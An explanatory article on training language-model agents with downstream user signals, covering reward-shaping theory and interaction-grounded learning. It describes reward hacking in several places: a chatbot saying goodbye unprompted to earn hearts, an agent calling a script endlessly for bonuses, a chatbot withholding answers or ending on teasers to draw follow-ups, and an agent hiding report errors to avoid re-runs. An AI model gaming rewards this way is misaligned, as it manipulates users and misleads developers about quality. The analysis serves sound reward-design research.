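# Downstream User Signals as Rewards for Language-Model Agents

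## What downstream signals are and how they become rewards

Companies that run language-model agents record what users do after an agent finishes a task, and some train the agent on these records. An agent here is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a database or a file editor. Suppose an agent writes a sales report for a manager, who later asks for the same report again. She may want it redone because it left out a region, or she may want it every week because it was good. The wording can be identical in both cases, and a training pipeline that uses only the request will then treat them alike.

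The repeated request, or re-run, is a downstream signal, which is an event after the agent's output that developers record and treat as evidence of the output's quality. The intended outcome is what the developers want the agent to achieve, in this case a correct report that helps the manager run her team. Developers can rarely observe this outcome, so they reward a proxy, which is something measurable that they use in its place.

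Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on a proxy. The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives every possible output a probability in a given situation. In a language model, the policy is determined by the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The policy produces an output, the developers assign it a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs with a high reward more probable and outputs with a low reward less probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on the field, explains that classical reinforcement learning assumes a reward function is available. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write down a function for a good sales report. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that predicts a signal or a human judgement, and use its prediction as the reward. In reinforcement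 learning from human feedback, the standard form of this method, annotators compare outputs and the reward model learns from their choices. Downstream signals replace those choices with users' own behaviour.

### From a user's action to a change in the weights

Developers first have to choose which user action to count. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a signal for Meta's AI chatbot that was plentiful, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and plainly positive or negative. A re-run, for example, would fail the third condition. They concede that the choice often begins with "vibes". They settled on the heart emoji that users can attach to a response. In their regression, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with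 5% for the thumbs-up. The regression controls for first-day activity, but it cannot show whether the hearted responses brought people back or whether people who would have returned anyway also tend to give hearts.

The client, the program on the user's side, then has to record the action, and it records only what its programmers built it to record. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the team behind the RLinf training framework altered Continue, an open-source coding assistant, because the original sent back no user feedback. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains personal agents while people use them. Its server trains on main-line turns and ignores side turns, such as tidying the agent's memory. Each request also carries a session identifier that ties it to a conversation, so the system can use the manager's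 next request to judge the old sales report only if she types it beneath that report rather than in a new conversation.

Developers also choose how long to wait for a signal. The altered Continue plugin counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit first, so it treats slow readers as dissatisfied. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) use several windows at once for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. They predict what a user will do over the next few messages and whether the user will return within a given number of days. With a one-message window, the manager's second request looks like a retry, but with a seven-day window it is a return, which most developers count in the agent's favour.

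Next, the event needs a label. Wang and colleagues use a language model as the judge. It receives the agent's output, the next message, and whether a user or a tool produced that message, and it assigns +1, −1 or 0. Their prompt counts a user's request to "redo, retry, or repeat" the same action as a negative sign, and it instructs the judge not to treat a request for changes as a neutral new instruction. The judge receives no date, so if a manager types "do it again" under last Monday's report to request this week's, it will probably give the report a −1, however good it was.

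In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used formulas instead of a judge to turn logs into labels. They did this at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends or fictional characters. One formula assigns a response 0 if the user pressed the regenerate button and 1 if not. Another assigns 0 to the last *K* responses of a conversation and 1 to all earlier ones, so with *K* = 1 a response counts as engaging whenever the user answers it.

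Formulas like these are crude, but a model that reads the text also makes errors. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) marked by hand which user messages in 109 conversations contained feedback on the previous response, then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any.

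The label becomes a reward when somebody puts numbers on it, and the numbers have consequences. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked case from the code editor Cursor, whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. They assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to silence. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

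0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 25%. The two numbers thus decide how sure the model must be before it interrupts anyone. (The reward in the actual product also takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.) Where there are many signals, the developers must weigh them against one another. Zhu and colleagues predict 39 behaviours and add up the predictions with a weight on each, and the sign of the weight states whether they regard the behaviour as good or bad. Han and colleagues had to deal with scarcity as well, since users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. They raised the share of hearts to 10% in the data for their reward model, and then gave its prediction a modest weight beside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

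The last step is to update the model's weights. Developers decide how much data to gather first and how soon to put the new model in front of users. Wang and colleagues update after every 16 samples in their personal-agent experiments, while Cursor's cycle takes hours. Irvine and colleagues did not update their chatbot's weights. Instead, the chatbot drafts several responses and shows the one that the reward model scores highest. Wang and colleagues also use more than a numerical reward where they can. When a reply contains a usable correction, their judge condenses it into a short hint, and training moves the policy towards the wording that the same model favours when the hint is in its prompt. A bare "do it again" contains no correction, so for the sales report, training would probably use only the −1, without the manager's reason for asking.

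### What the signals can mean

Every signal in common use has a standard, plausible interpretation, but also at least one other that would reverse the label.

| Signal | Usual reading | An opposite reading |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run | The output failed | It was good enough to want again |
| Reply | A correction or rephrasing means failure; thanks mean success | A good draft gave the user a new idea; the thanks are for help that the agent should have refused |
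| Kept edit | The code or text was right | Nobody has looked at it since |
| Accepted suggestion | It was useful | It was short and obvious, or the user deleted it a minute later |
| Return | The product helped | The problem is still there, or the visit is habit |
| Reuse of an artefact (code, a skill, a stored memory) | The artefact works | It was the nearest thing to hand, faults included |
| Thumbs-up or heart | The response was good | The user was saying goodbye, or liked the tone |

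The end of a conversation can be read as a sign of failure or of success. The length formula of Irvine and colleagues always counts the last response before the user leaves as a failure. Han and colleagues observe that people often use the heart to close a conversation warmly, so in their data the last response is unusually likely to be a success. Users stop replying after both good and bad exchanges. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of messages to ChatGPT, describes short thank-you notes as a frequent close to a successful exchange, and finds that outright expressions of frustration were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue.

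Praise has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random prompts. They read the conversations and found users praising the model for complying with improper requests. In one of their two datasets, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around the model's safety rules.

Whether an agent's code survives unedited is a flawed reward because it depends on where the code sits. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of agent-written code in 215 open-source repositories, found that a file's size and recent history predict whether somebody will modify the agent's code better than the code itself does. An agent could therefore seem to write better code by putting it in files that people rarely change. This is a problem for the approach in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), which assumes that users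 edit responses they dislike and so treats the distance between the draft and the user's version as a possible reward. Measured survival also depends on the method used. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed the same lines of code with different tracking methods and units of counting. These choices alone changed whether code by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, appeared to be modified later or sooner than human code, although few of the differences were significant once they allowed for lines in one repository changing together.

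Acceptance of a suggestion comes earlier and is easier to count. GitHub tells customers of its Copilot coding assistant that a rising acceptance rate is a sign of growing trust and usefulness. But in GitHub's *The road to better completions*, Shengyu Fu writes that focusing heavily on acceptance can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

Some causes have nothing to do with the content of the output. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compares answers shown as the model writes them with stored answers shown all at once. The stored answers came from the same model in reply to the same prompt, yet they won only 22% of the 474 decisive votes. A reward model trained on such votes would learn partly from how the answers were displayed.

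### Why developers want them anyway

Downstream signals are attractive partly because they cost less than hand annotation. Irvine and colleagues contrast their method with annotation by contractors, who must rank tens of thousands of responses by hand for each system. Their own dataset has 50 million partial conversations, with labels taken from the logs at no extra cost. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject every suggestion it shows. Sometimes a better measure exists but is impractical at this scale. Zhu and colleagues would like to track their users' symptoms with the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, but it burdens users, and those who drop out bias the result. Return visits, by contrast, are logged automatically. They also argue, reasonably, that the chatbot can only help people clinically if they come back, but a return visit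 doesn't show that a person's symptoms have improved.

The other attraction is that the users are real. Developers train most coding agents in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues note in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Training with live users avoids the error that comes from modelling a person. Han and colleagues make a related complaint that annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share the public's priorities.

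All this holds for a company that already has a popular product. The RLinf team did not have enough live usage for its experiment, so it used a language model, instead of programmers, to score the completions. Wang and colleagues likewise tested their personal agents on simulated users. Their results show that the loop runs and that the policy moves towards the reward, but they do not show how well real user behaviour would work as the source of that reward.

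### Misreading and gaming

Misreading occurs when the training pipeline interprets an event incorrectly, as with the −1 for a good report that the manager wanted again. The agent did nothing to cause that error. Gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when the policy raises the proxy without achieving the intended outcome. If the agent loses a point for each re-run, training could push it towards writing reports whose errors are harder to spot, or towards assuring the manager in a closing note that the figures are final. Either change would reduce re-runs without improving the reports.

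Misreading a user signal distorts what the model learns even if the model doesn't exploit the error. Suppose the ten-second rule is combined with Cursor's illustrative reward, and users accept only useful suggestions but take too long to accept a fifth of them. A suggestion with probability *q* of being useful then has a recorded acceptance rate of 0.8*q*. Showing it raises the expected reward only when 0.8*q* exceeds 0.25, so *q* must exceed about 31%, rather than the 25% the designers intended. The model therefore learns to show fewer suggestions than they wanted. If the slow cases are mostly long suggestions, which take longer to read, it will also learn to keep its suggestions short.

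Misreading a signal often makes it possible for a policy to game it. In the training data that Han and colleagues used at Meta, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Labeling those messages as especially good responses was a misreading, because users were often responding to the farewell. The policy trained hardest on the reward then gamed it by saying goodbye to users who had given no sign of leaving.

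Misread signals and gamed signals call for different checks. A developer can find misreadings in old logs, by asking a sample of users why they ran the task again, or by recording the date, which Wang and colleagues' judge is not given. Old logs reveal much less about gaming, because the policy that produced them was not yet training on the reward. Before Han and colleagues optimised for hearts, their reward model's scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in live heart rates, yet the policy still learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye. Even if nearly every re-run in the logs followed a bad report, an agent could still learn to prevent the re-run without improving the report.

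## Theory: when a bonus changes what the agent learns

Developers often add a reward for a user event to their existing rewards, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. This is a kind of reward shaping, in which the agent receives intermediate rewards on top of the main one so that it learns faster or in a direction the developers prefer. If the main reward comes only when a long task succeeds, an untrained agent may almost never receive it and so has little to learn from. A bonus for signs of progress gives the agent something to learn from earlier. But the bonus can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, and in 1999 three researchers worked out which bonuses can never do this.

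### The bicycle that rode in circles

Shaping comes from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for each step towards a behaviour it can't yet perform. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, applied it to an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On every lap it collected rewards while approaching the goal and lost nothing while riding away. Klassen (2016) quotes their description of the circling in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of that name.

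Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this indefinitely and eventually collect more reward than it could by reaching the goal. The remedy is to subtract 3 for each step back. A step forward and back then totals −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

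### Why potential-based bonuses cancel

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) turned this remedy into a general rule. It describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such transition. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 received *t* steps from now is worth γᵗ today.

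The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. In a maze this could be minus the estimated number of steps to the exit. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the main reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

It gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back down.

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and stops at sₙ. The shaping rewards, each discounted to the start, add up to

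[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on down the line. A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum. If U is the discounted total of the main rewards, the agent's total with shaping is

U + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

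*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives this formula for tasks that end. The agent's actions cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it is the potential of the starting state. If the designer also sets the potential of the final state to 0, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) disappears, and shaping lowers the total for every run from s₀ by the same Φ(s₀). This leaves the order of the policies' expected returns unchanged, so the policy that was best without shaping is still best with it.

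The 1999 proof reaches the same conclusion for each decision separately. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. As Klassen sets out the argument, Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped task. The shaped values are therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The identity also holds for suboptimal policies, so a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum in the shaped task falls short by the same amount in the original.

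*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the task. A different kind of bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but its safety depends on that task's details.

### A worked example: the reused script

Suppose a coding agent has saved a script it can call at any time. It receives a reward of 1 for finishing the task. The developers want the agent to use what it has built, so they add a reward of 0.2 for each reuse. Let the discount factor γ be 0.95, and assume the script does not help with this task.

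If the agent finishes immediately, it earns 1. If it calls the script once and then finishes, it earns 0.2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15. With *k* calls before finishing, the total is 4 − 3 × 0.95ᵏ, which grows with every extra call. An agent that never finishes earns 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95² + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4, so the best policy is to call the script forever.

A flat bonus causes this only if it exceeds the value lost when an extra call delays the final reward by one step, which is 1 − γ, or 0.05. A bonus of 0.04 would therefore do no harm here, although it isn't potential-based. However, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all language-model training frameworks set γ to 1. Delay then doesn't reduce the final reward, so any positive bonus makes another call worthwhile, and only a limit on the number of steps keeps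 the total finite. With a limit of 50 steps, the agent would call the script 49 times, finish on the last step and receive a total reward of 10.8.

For a potential-based version, let Φ be 0 until the agent has used the script in this task, 0.2/0.95 (about 0.21) afterwards, and 0 once the task ends. The first call still earns the agent 0.2, because 0.95 × 0.21 − 0 = 0.2. A second call doesn't change the potential, so the agent receives 0.95 × 0.21 − 0.21, a loss of about 0.01. When the agent finishes, it gives back 0.21.

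| What the agent does | No bonus | 0.2 per reuse | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reuses once, then finishes | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Reuses ten times, then finishes | 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.60 |
| Reuses for ever | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The potential-based column matches the column without a bonus because the starting potential is 0, which leaves no constant to subtract. The agent also still has a reason to reuse the script when it is useful. Suppose one call raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%. With or without the potential-based bonus, finishing at once is worth 0.6, and calling the script first is worth 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

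Developers could instead give the 0.2 bonus only once per task. That ends the loop, but making one useless call and then finishing still earns 1.15, compared with 1 for finishing without it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for rewards written by a language model, between a one-time milestone bonus, which cannot accumulate but can still change which run scores best, and a bonus given at every step, which can favour long runs and delayed finishing. Developers could also make the bonus depend on success. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives a bonus for a skill only if a later task uses it and succeeds.

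### Conditions, and what happens before training is finished

The cancellation depends on how a run ends. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states, a good one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and a worthless one with no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the good ending is worth 100 + 10γ and the worthless one 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Removing only the shaping reward for the last move doesn't fix this, because the same difference in potential can arise one step earlier. The potential of the last state has to be 0 wherever a run stops, including when it hits a step limit. Otherwise, if the potential is a judge's estimate of progress on a sales report, for example, the agent could stop at a promising draft and keep the shaping reward.

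When γ is 1, the theorem also needs a condition that keeps total reward finite. Klassen's version requires every policy to eventually reach a final state, after which the agent can receive no more reward. A fixed step limit serves the same purpose in practice.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate, and it can change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko to keep revising its potential while the agent learns. The number added on arrival in a state must still equal the number subtracted on departure, or the terms don't cancel. A language model that supplies the potential may break this condition by scoring the same state 0.6 on one call and 0.7 on the next. A trainer can avoid the problem by storing the first score and using it both times.

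All of this concerns the best possible policy, but developers deploy whatever policy they have when training stops. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how shaping affects Q-learning during training. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action and corrects the estimates from experience. Given the same experience, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same corrections as one that doesn't but had Φ(s) added to its initial estimates for each state s. The two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all such learners do.

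A potential is thus equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is. The best guess is each state's true optimal value, which leaves the learner almost nothing to find out. Ng and colleagues approximated this value in their maze experiments by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, because a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. A bad guess can make learning much slower than no guess at all. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the task just to find the goal.

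The script example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the developers set Φ to 5 after the first reuse instead of 0.21. Finishing from that state now earns 1 − 5 = −4, while each further call earns −0.25. Finishing is still the better choice, because calling the script for ever earns −0.25 / 0.05 = −5 in total. But a learner whose estimates started at 0 would at first compare −4 with −0.25, and finishing would look better only once it took account of 32 further calls. If the developers stopped training before then, they could deploy an agent that kept calling the script, even though the bonus met every condition of the theorem.

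Experiments on learning speed have had mixed results, as expected if speed depends heavily on the choice of potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converted exploration bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small simulated environments, this kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed for a humanoid robot learning to move.

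### What the theorem guarantees in language-model training

Researchers who train language models use the word "shaping" loosely. Yang and colleagues list rewards for response length, correct format, style, grammar and step-by-step progress. They describe shaping as a way to speed up or direct learning without substantially altering the optimal policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for most items on their list. For example, a reward for brevity makes the shorter of two equally correct answers score higher, and no later term cancels that advantage. Developers often want this effect, but it changes the objective. Yang and colleagues also warn that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

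Several papers from 2026 do use the potential-based form, with a model's estimate of progress as the potential. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) adds such a term to a reward for success and proves that the optimal policy stays the same. The paper concludes that shaping does not introduce "deceptive" or "short-sighted" behaviour. This is true of the optimal policy, but a partly trained policy can still be short-sighted, as in the example with Φ = 5. The paper also claims that the learning algorithm still converges, but this claim does not cover how quickly it converges.

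*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has a language model score states between 0 and 1 and uses the scores as potentials, so a bad score can waste training time but cannot change which policy is optimal. The paper contrasts this with Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model designs a general reward function and a bad output can change the optimal policy. It also notes that, in practice, the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the scores are malformed or out of range.

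*HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) is the work closest to language-model agents. An agent's harness is the program around the language model, and theirs learns when to retrieve information, call a tool, check a result, revise or submit. Yi and Song prove that potential-based shaping lowers every policy's expected score by the same constant, and that a bonus for an action such as checking can make unnecessary checks optimal. In their experiments, they use no shaping and reward only the quality of the final result. On a modified version of τ-bench's retail tasks, which test agents that use tools to serve customers, quality rose by 18.2 percentage points over the original harness. So an agent can learn when to check its work without a bonus for checking, at least on these tasks. Yi and Song did not train a version with such a bonus, so the harm it can do is only a theoretical result here. The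 same scoring procedure supplied the training reward and the evaluation, so the gain is somewhat less reliable than it looks.

A strictly potential-based bonus has no effect in one common set-up. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, scores each response as a whole and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With γ = 1 and a final potential of 0, the shaping rewards for a complete response add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. This sum is the same for every response in the group, so subtracting the average removes it. Shaping can only help a method that assigns credit to individual steps, for instance by learning to predict the return from a partial response.

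*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does get an effect in this set-up, because it does not reset the potential at the end. It scores the quality of a model's reasoning, and the shaping rewards for a response add up to the score of the finished reasoning. The paper presents a theorem that the optimal policy is unchanged. But that final score is the end term that must be 0 under Grześ's formula, since it differs between responses and can change their order. If only correct answers receive the bonus, the result may be harmless, because the model merely learns to prefer some correct answers to others. If wrong answers receive it too, the potential-based form does not prevent a wrong answer with high-scoring reasoning from earning more than a right one, which could happen depending on the bonus's size.

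### Why bonuses for user events rarely qualify

A typical reward for a user event is a fixed amount each time the event occurs. The agent earns reward when the user replies, returns or accepts a suggestion, and keeps that reward when the conversation ends. The bicycle example and the reward of 0.2 per reuse have the same structure, but with user events the agent needs a person to complete the loop.

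Suppose a chatbot earns 1 for answering a question fully, after which the user leaves, and 0.2 whenever the user writes again. It can hold back part of the answer and hope for a follow-up. If the user writes again with probability *p*, holding back once and then answering fully earns

*p*(0.2 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.15*p*,

which is more than 1 when *p* exceeds about 87%. With a user who writes again 80% of the time, the chatbot does better to answer at once. But *p* is not fixed. The chatbot can raise it by ending on a teaser, by promising that the missing part is nearly ready, or by being pleasant enough that the user doesn't mind asking. If these tactics raise *p* to 90%, holding back earns 1.035 and becomes the better policy. A script responds in the same way however often the agent calls it, whereas a user's habits, trust and patience depend partly on what the agent has done before. Training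 on the event therefore rewards changes in the user as well as improvements in the answers.

Developers could make such a bonus potential-based by keeping a running total of the bonuses they have given and deducting it, adjusted for discounting, when the interaction ends. They would have to decide what counts as the end. If each visit is a separate run, the agent may be able to influence Φ(s₀), the potential at the start of a visit, through its behavior during the previous one. Treating all of a user's visits as one long run solves this problem but postpones the deduction, perhaps by months, and many users leave without any event that marks the end.

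A more basic limit is that the theorem helps only developers who have a main reward they trust, because it preserves the optimal policy for that reward. The coding agent in the example had one, since it received a reward of 1 for finishing the task. But in Cursor's illustrative reward for Tab, acceptance and rejection are the main reward. Subtracting all the reward from accepted suggestions at the end would leave the model with nothing to learn from. When an event serves as the main reward, a potential-based form cannot make up for a weak connection between that event and the intended outcome.

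## Theory: what a re-run or a return reveals about success

How well a re-run or a return tracks success depends on the user's reason for it, which logs rarely record. Inferring the cause of a re-run requires knowing how often the agent succeeds, how often users re-run a task after a success, and how often they re-run it after a failure.

### One event, two causes

Suppose 70% of an agent's runs succeed, and users re-run the task after 60% of failures and 30% of successes. Out of 100 runs, the 30 failures lead to 18 re-runs and the 70 successes lead to 21. The re-run rate is 39%, and 21 of the 39 re-runs (54%) follow a success.

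A re-run is still evidence of failure, because it is twice as likely after a failure as after a success. It raises the probability that the original run failed from 30% to 46%. But a pipeline that assigns −1 to every run a user repeats would penalize more successful runs than failed ones. It would also miss 12 of the 30 failures, because those users didn't ask again.

The label gets less accurate as the agent improves. If 95% of runs succeeded and users kept the same habits, about 90% of re-runs would follow a success.

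Returns work the same way. Suppose users come back within a week after 50% of successes, and after 40% of failures because their problem is still unsolved. A return then raises the probability of success only from 70% to 74%.

Wrong labels on single runs do not necessarily mislead training, which depends on comparisons between outputs. If *V* is the agent's success rate, its re-run rate is

0.3*V* + 0.6(1 − *V*) = 0.6 − 0.3*V*.

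As long as users re-run 30% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones, a better agent always has a lower re-run rate, and the noise only slows learning. Raising success by five points lowers the re-run rate by 1.5 points, and detecting that drop takes about 13 times as many runs as detecting the change in success directly.

The ranking can fail when users respond to different agents in different ways.

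| Agent | Success rate | Re-runs after a failure | Re-runs after a success | Overall re-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 60% | 30% | 39% |
| Better | 80% | 60% | 50% | 52% |
| Worse | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Users re-run half of the better agent's successful tasks, perhaps because its reports are good enough to order every week. They give up after most of the worse agent's failures. A penalty on re-runs therefore gives the highest score to the worst of the three agents. Rewarding re-runs would rank these three correctly, but with the original re-run rates of 60% after a failure and 30% after a success, it would favour an agent that always fails.

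### Learning the meaning of a signal

Developers usually decide in advance what a re-run means. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked when a learner could work out the meaning of such feedback for itself. The learner sees a context (such as a user's request), takes an action and receives feedback. The action also earns a reward, 1 for success or 0 for failure, which the learner never sees. Their examples include a smart speaker whose owner has a personal way of showing annoyance.

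The learner searches for two things together: a policy, and a decoder that converts feedback into an estimated reward. Choosing whichever pair gives the highest estimated reward would fail, because a decoder that treats all feedback as success would always win. The learner instead maximises how far the policy's estimated reward exceeds that of a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. Xie and colleagues show that this difference equals

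(*V* − *V*_bad) × Δ,

where *V* and *V*_bad are the true success rates of the two policies. Δ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure. Because Δ is the same for every policy, a decoder with a positive Δ ranks all policies that beat the bad one correctly.

With the original re-run habits, a decoder that treats "no re-run" as success has a Δ of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Suppose the best available policy succeeds 70% of the time, the worst never does, and random actions succeed 10% of the time. The correct decoder paired with the best policy scores (0.7 − 0.1) × 0.3 = 0.18. The reversed decoder scores highest with the worst policy, at (0 − 0.1) × (−0.3) = 0.03, so the learner picks the correct pair. But if random actions succeeded half the time, the scores would be 0.06 and 0.15, and the learner would pick the decoder that treats re-runs as success, along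 with the policy that never succeeds.

The method therefore works only if random actions fail most of the time and the feedback contains some information about the reward. The feedback must also be independent of the context and the action once the reward is fixed, a condition called conditional independence. For re-runs, this means that users repeat 30% of successes regardless of the task or what the agent did.

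In a test with handwritten digits, the learner had to name the digit in a picture. It received a picture of a one if it was right and a zero if it was wrong, but wasn't told what either meant. After 60,000 random guesses it reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the actual reward. Xie and colleagues also show that sorting the feedback into groups without looking at the actions can fail. They construct ten tasks, each with a different digit meaning "right", in which random guessing produces the same mix of feedback pictures.

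### Why recurring tasks break the assumption

The 30% of successes that users re-run could be an average over two kinds of task. Suppose three quarters of tasks are one-offs, one quarter are weekly reports, and the agent succeeds on 70% of each. Suppose also that users re-run 10% of successful one-offs, 90% of successful reports, and 60% of failures of either kind. The overall rates are the same as before, but only 28% of re-runs of one-offs follow a success, compared with 78% of re-runs of weekly reports.

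A learner that gives re-runs the same meaning for all tasks now ranks agents incorrectly. A perfect agent has a re-run rate of 30%, while an agent that succeeds on every one-off task but fails on every weekly report has a rate of 22.5%. A penalty on re-runs therefore gives the second agent a higher reward.

Later versions of the theory relax conditional independence in different ways. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) lets feedback depend on the action as well as the reward, but not on the context. Its method learns a separate decoder for each action. This might suit the hearts that Meta's users gave to a chatbot that said goodbye, if "goodbye" were one of a few possible actions. But a language model has far too many possible responses for this, and the method would not help with weekly reports, where the difference is in the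 context.

*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti et al., 2022) makes the opposite assumption, that feedback may depend on the user and the context, but not on the action once the context and reward are fixed. The learner acts at random, then trains a model to guess from the context and feedback which action it took. Feedback can improve this guess only if it reveals something about the reward. If one action in ten is right, feedback after a success identifies the action with certainty, while feedback after a failure leaves nine candidates at about 11% each. A probability far above the 10% expected by chance therefore indicates a success. In a simulation where half the users gave every word the opposite meaning from the other half, the method separated the two groups.

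However, the jump shows only that something unusual happened. Maghakian and colleagues tested the method on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, where dislikes were about as hard to elicit as likes. A version that distinguished only success from its absence produced 34% more dislikes than the existing system. When they added a third state for dissatisfaction and told the learner which signal was definitely negative, dislikes no longer clearly increased.

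Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the first performance guarantees for this version in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They found that a fixed cut-off was fragile because a small error in the estimated probability could flip the reward from 0 to 1, so they replaced it with a gradual slope.

A learner using these methods could in principle discover that a re-run means one thing for weekly reports and another for one-off tasks, provided the context shows the type of task. But the methods also assume that the feedback and context together determine the reward exactly. A re-run alone doesn't determine the reward for a weekly report, because users re-run some reports that failed as well as ones that succeeded. The learner would need richer feedback, such as the wording of the request.

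Agents can also cause the recurrence. If an agent delivers its report as a template with a refresh button, users will probably re-run it more often than an equally correct report in plain text. Feedback then depends on the action as well as the context. Maghakian and colleagues call the problem intractable if this dependence can take any form. Xie, Saran and colleagues show why with an extreme case in which the feedback only repeats the context and the action. A learner cannot tell from any amount of such data which of two policies is better.

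Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, try to choose a decoder that makes the feedback conditionally independent of the context and action, given the decoder's output. They report better results than earlier methods in several simulations. But when the feedback is a yes-or-no event such as a re-run, a decoder can meet this condition trivially by treating the event itself as the reward, so meeting it doesn't show that the decoder has identified success.

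### Who reacts, and what silence means

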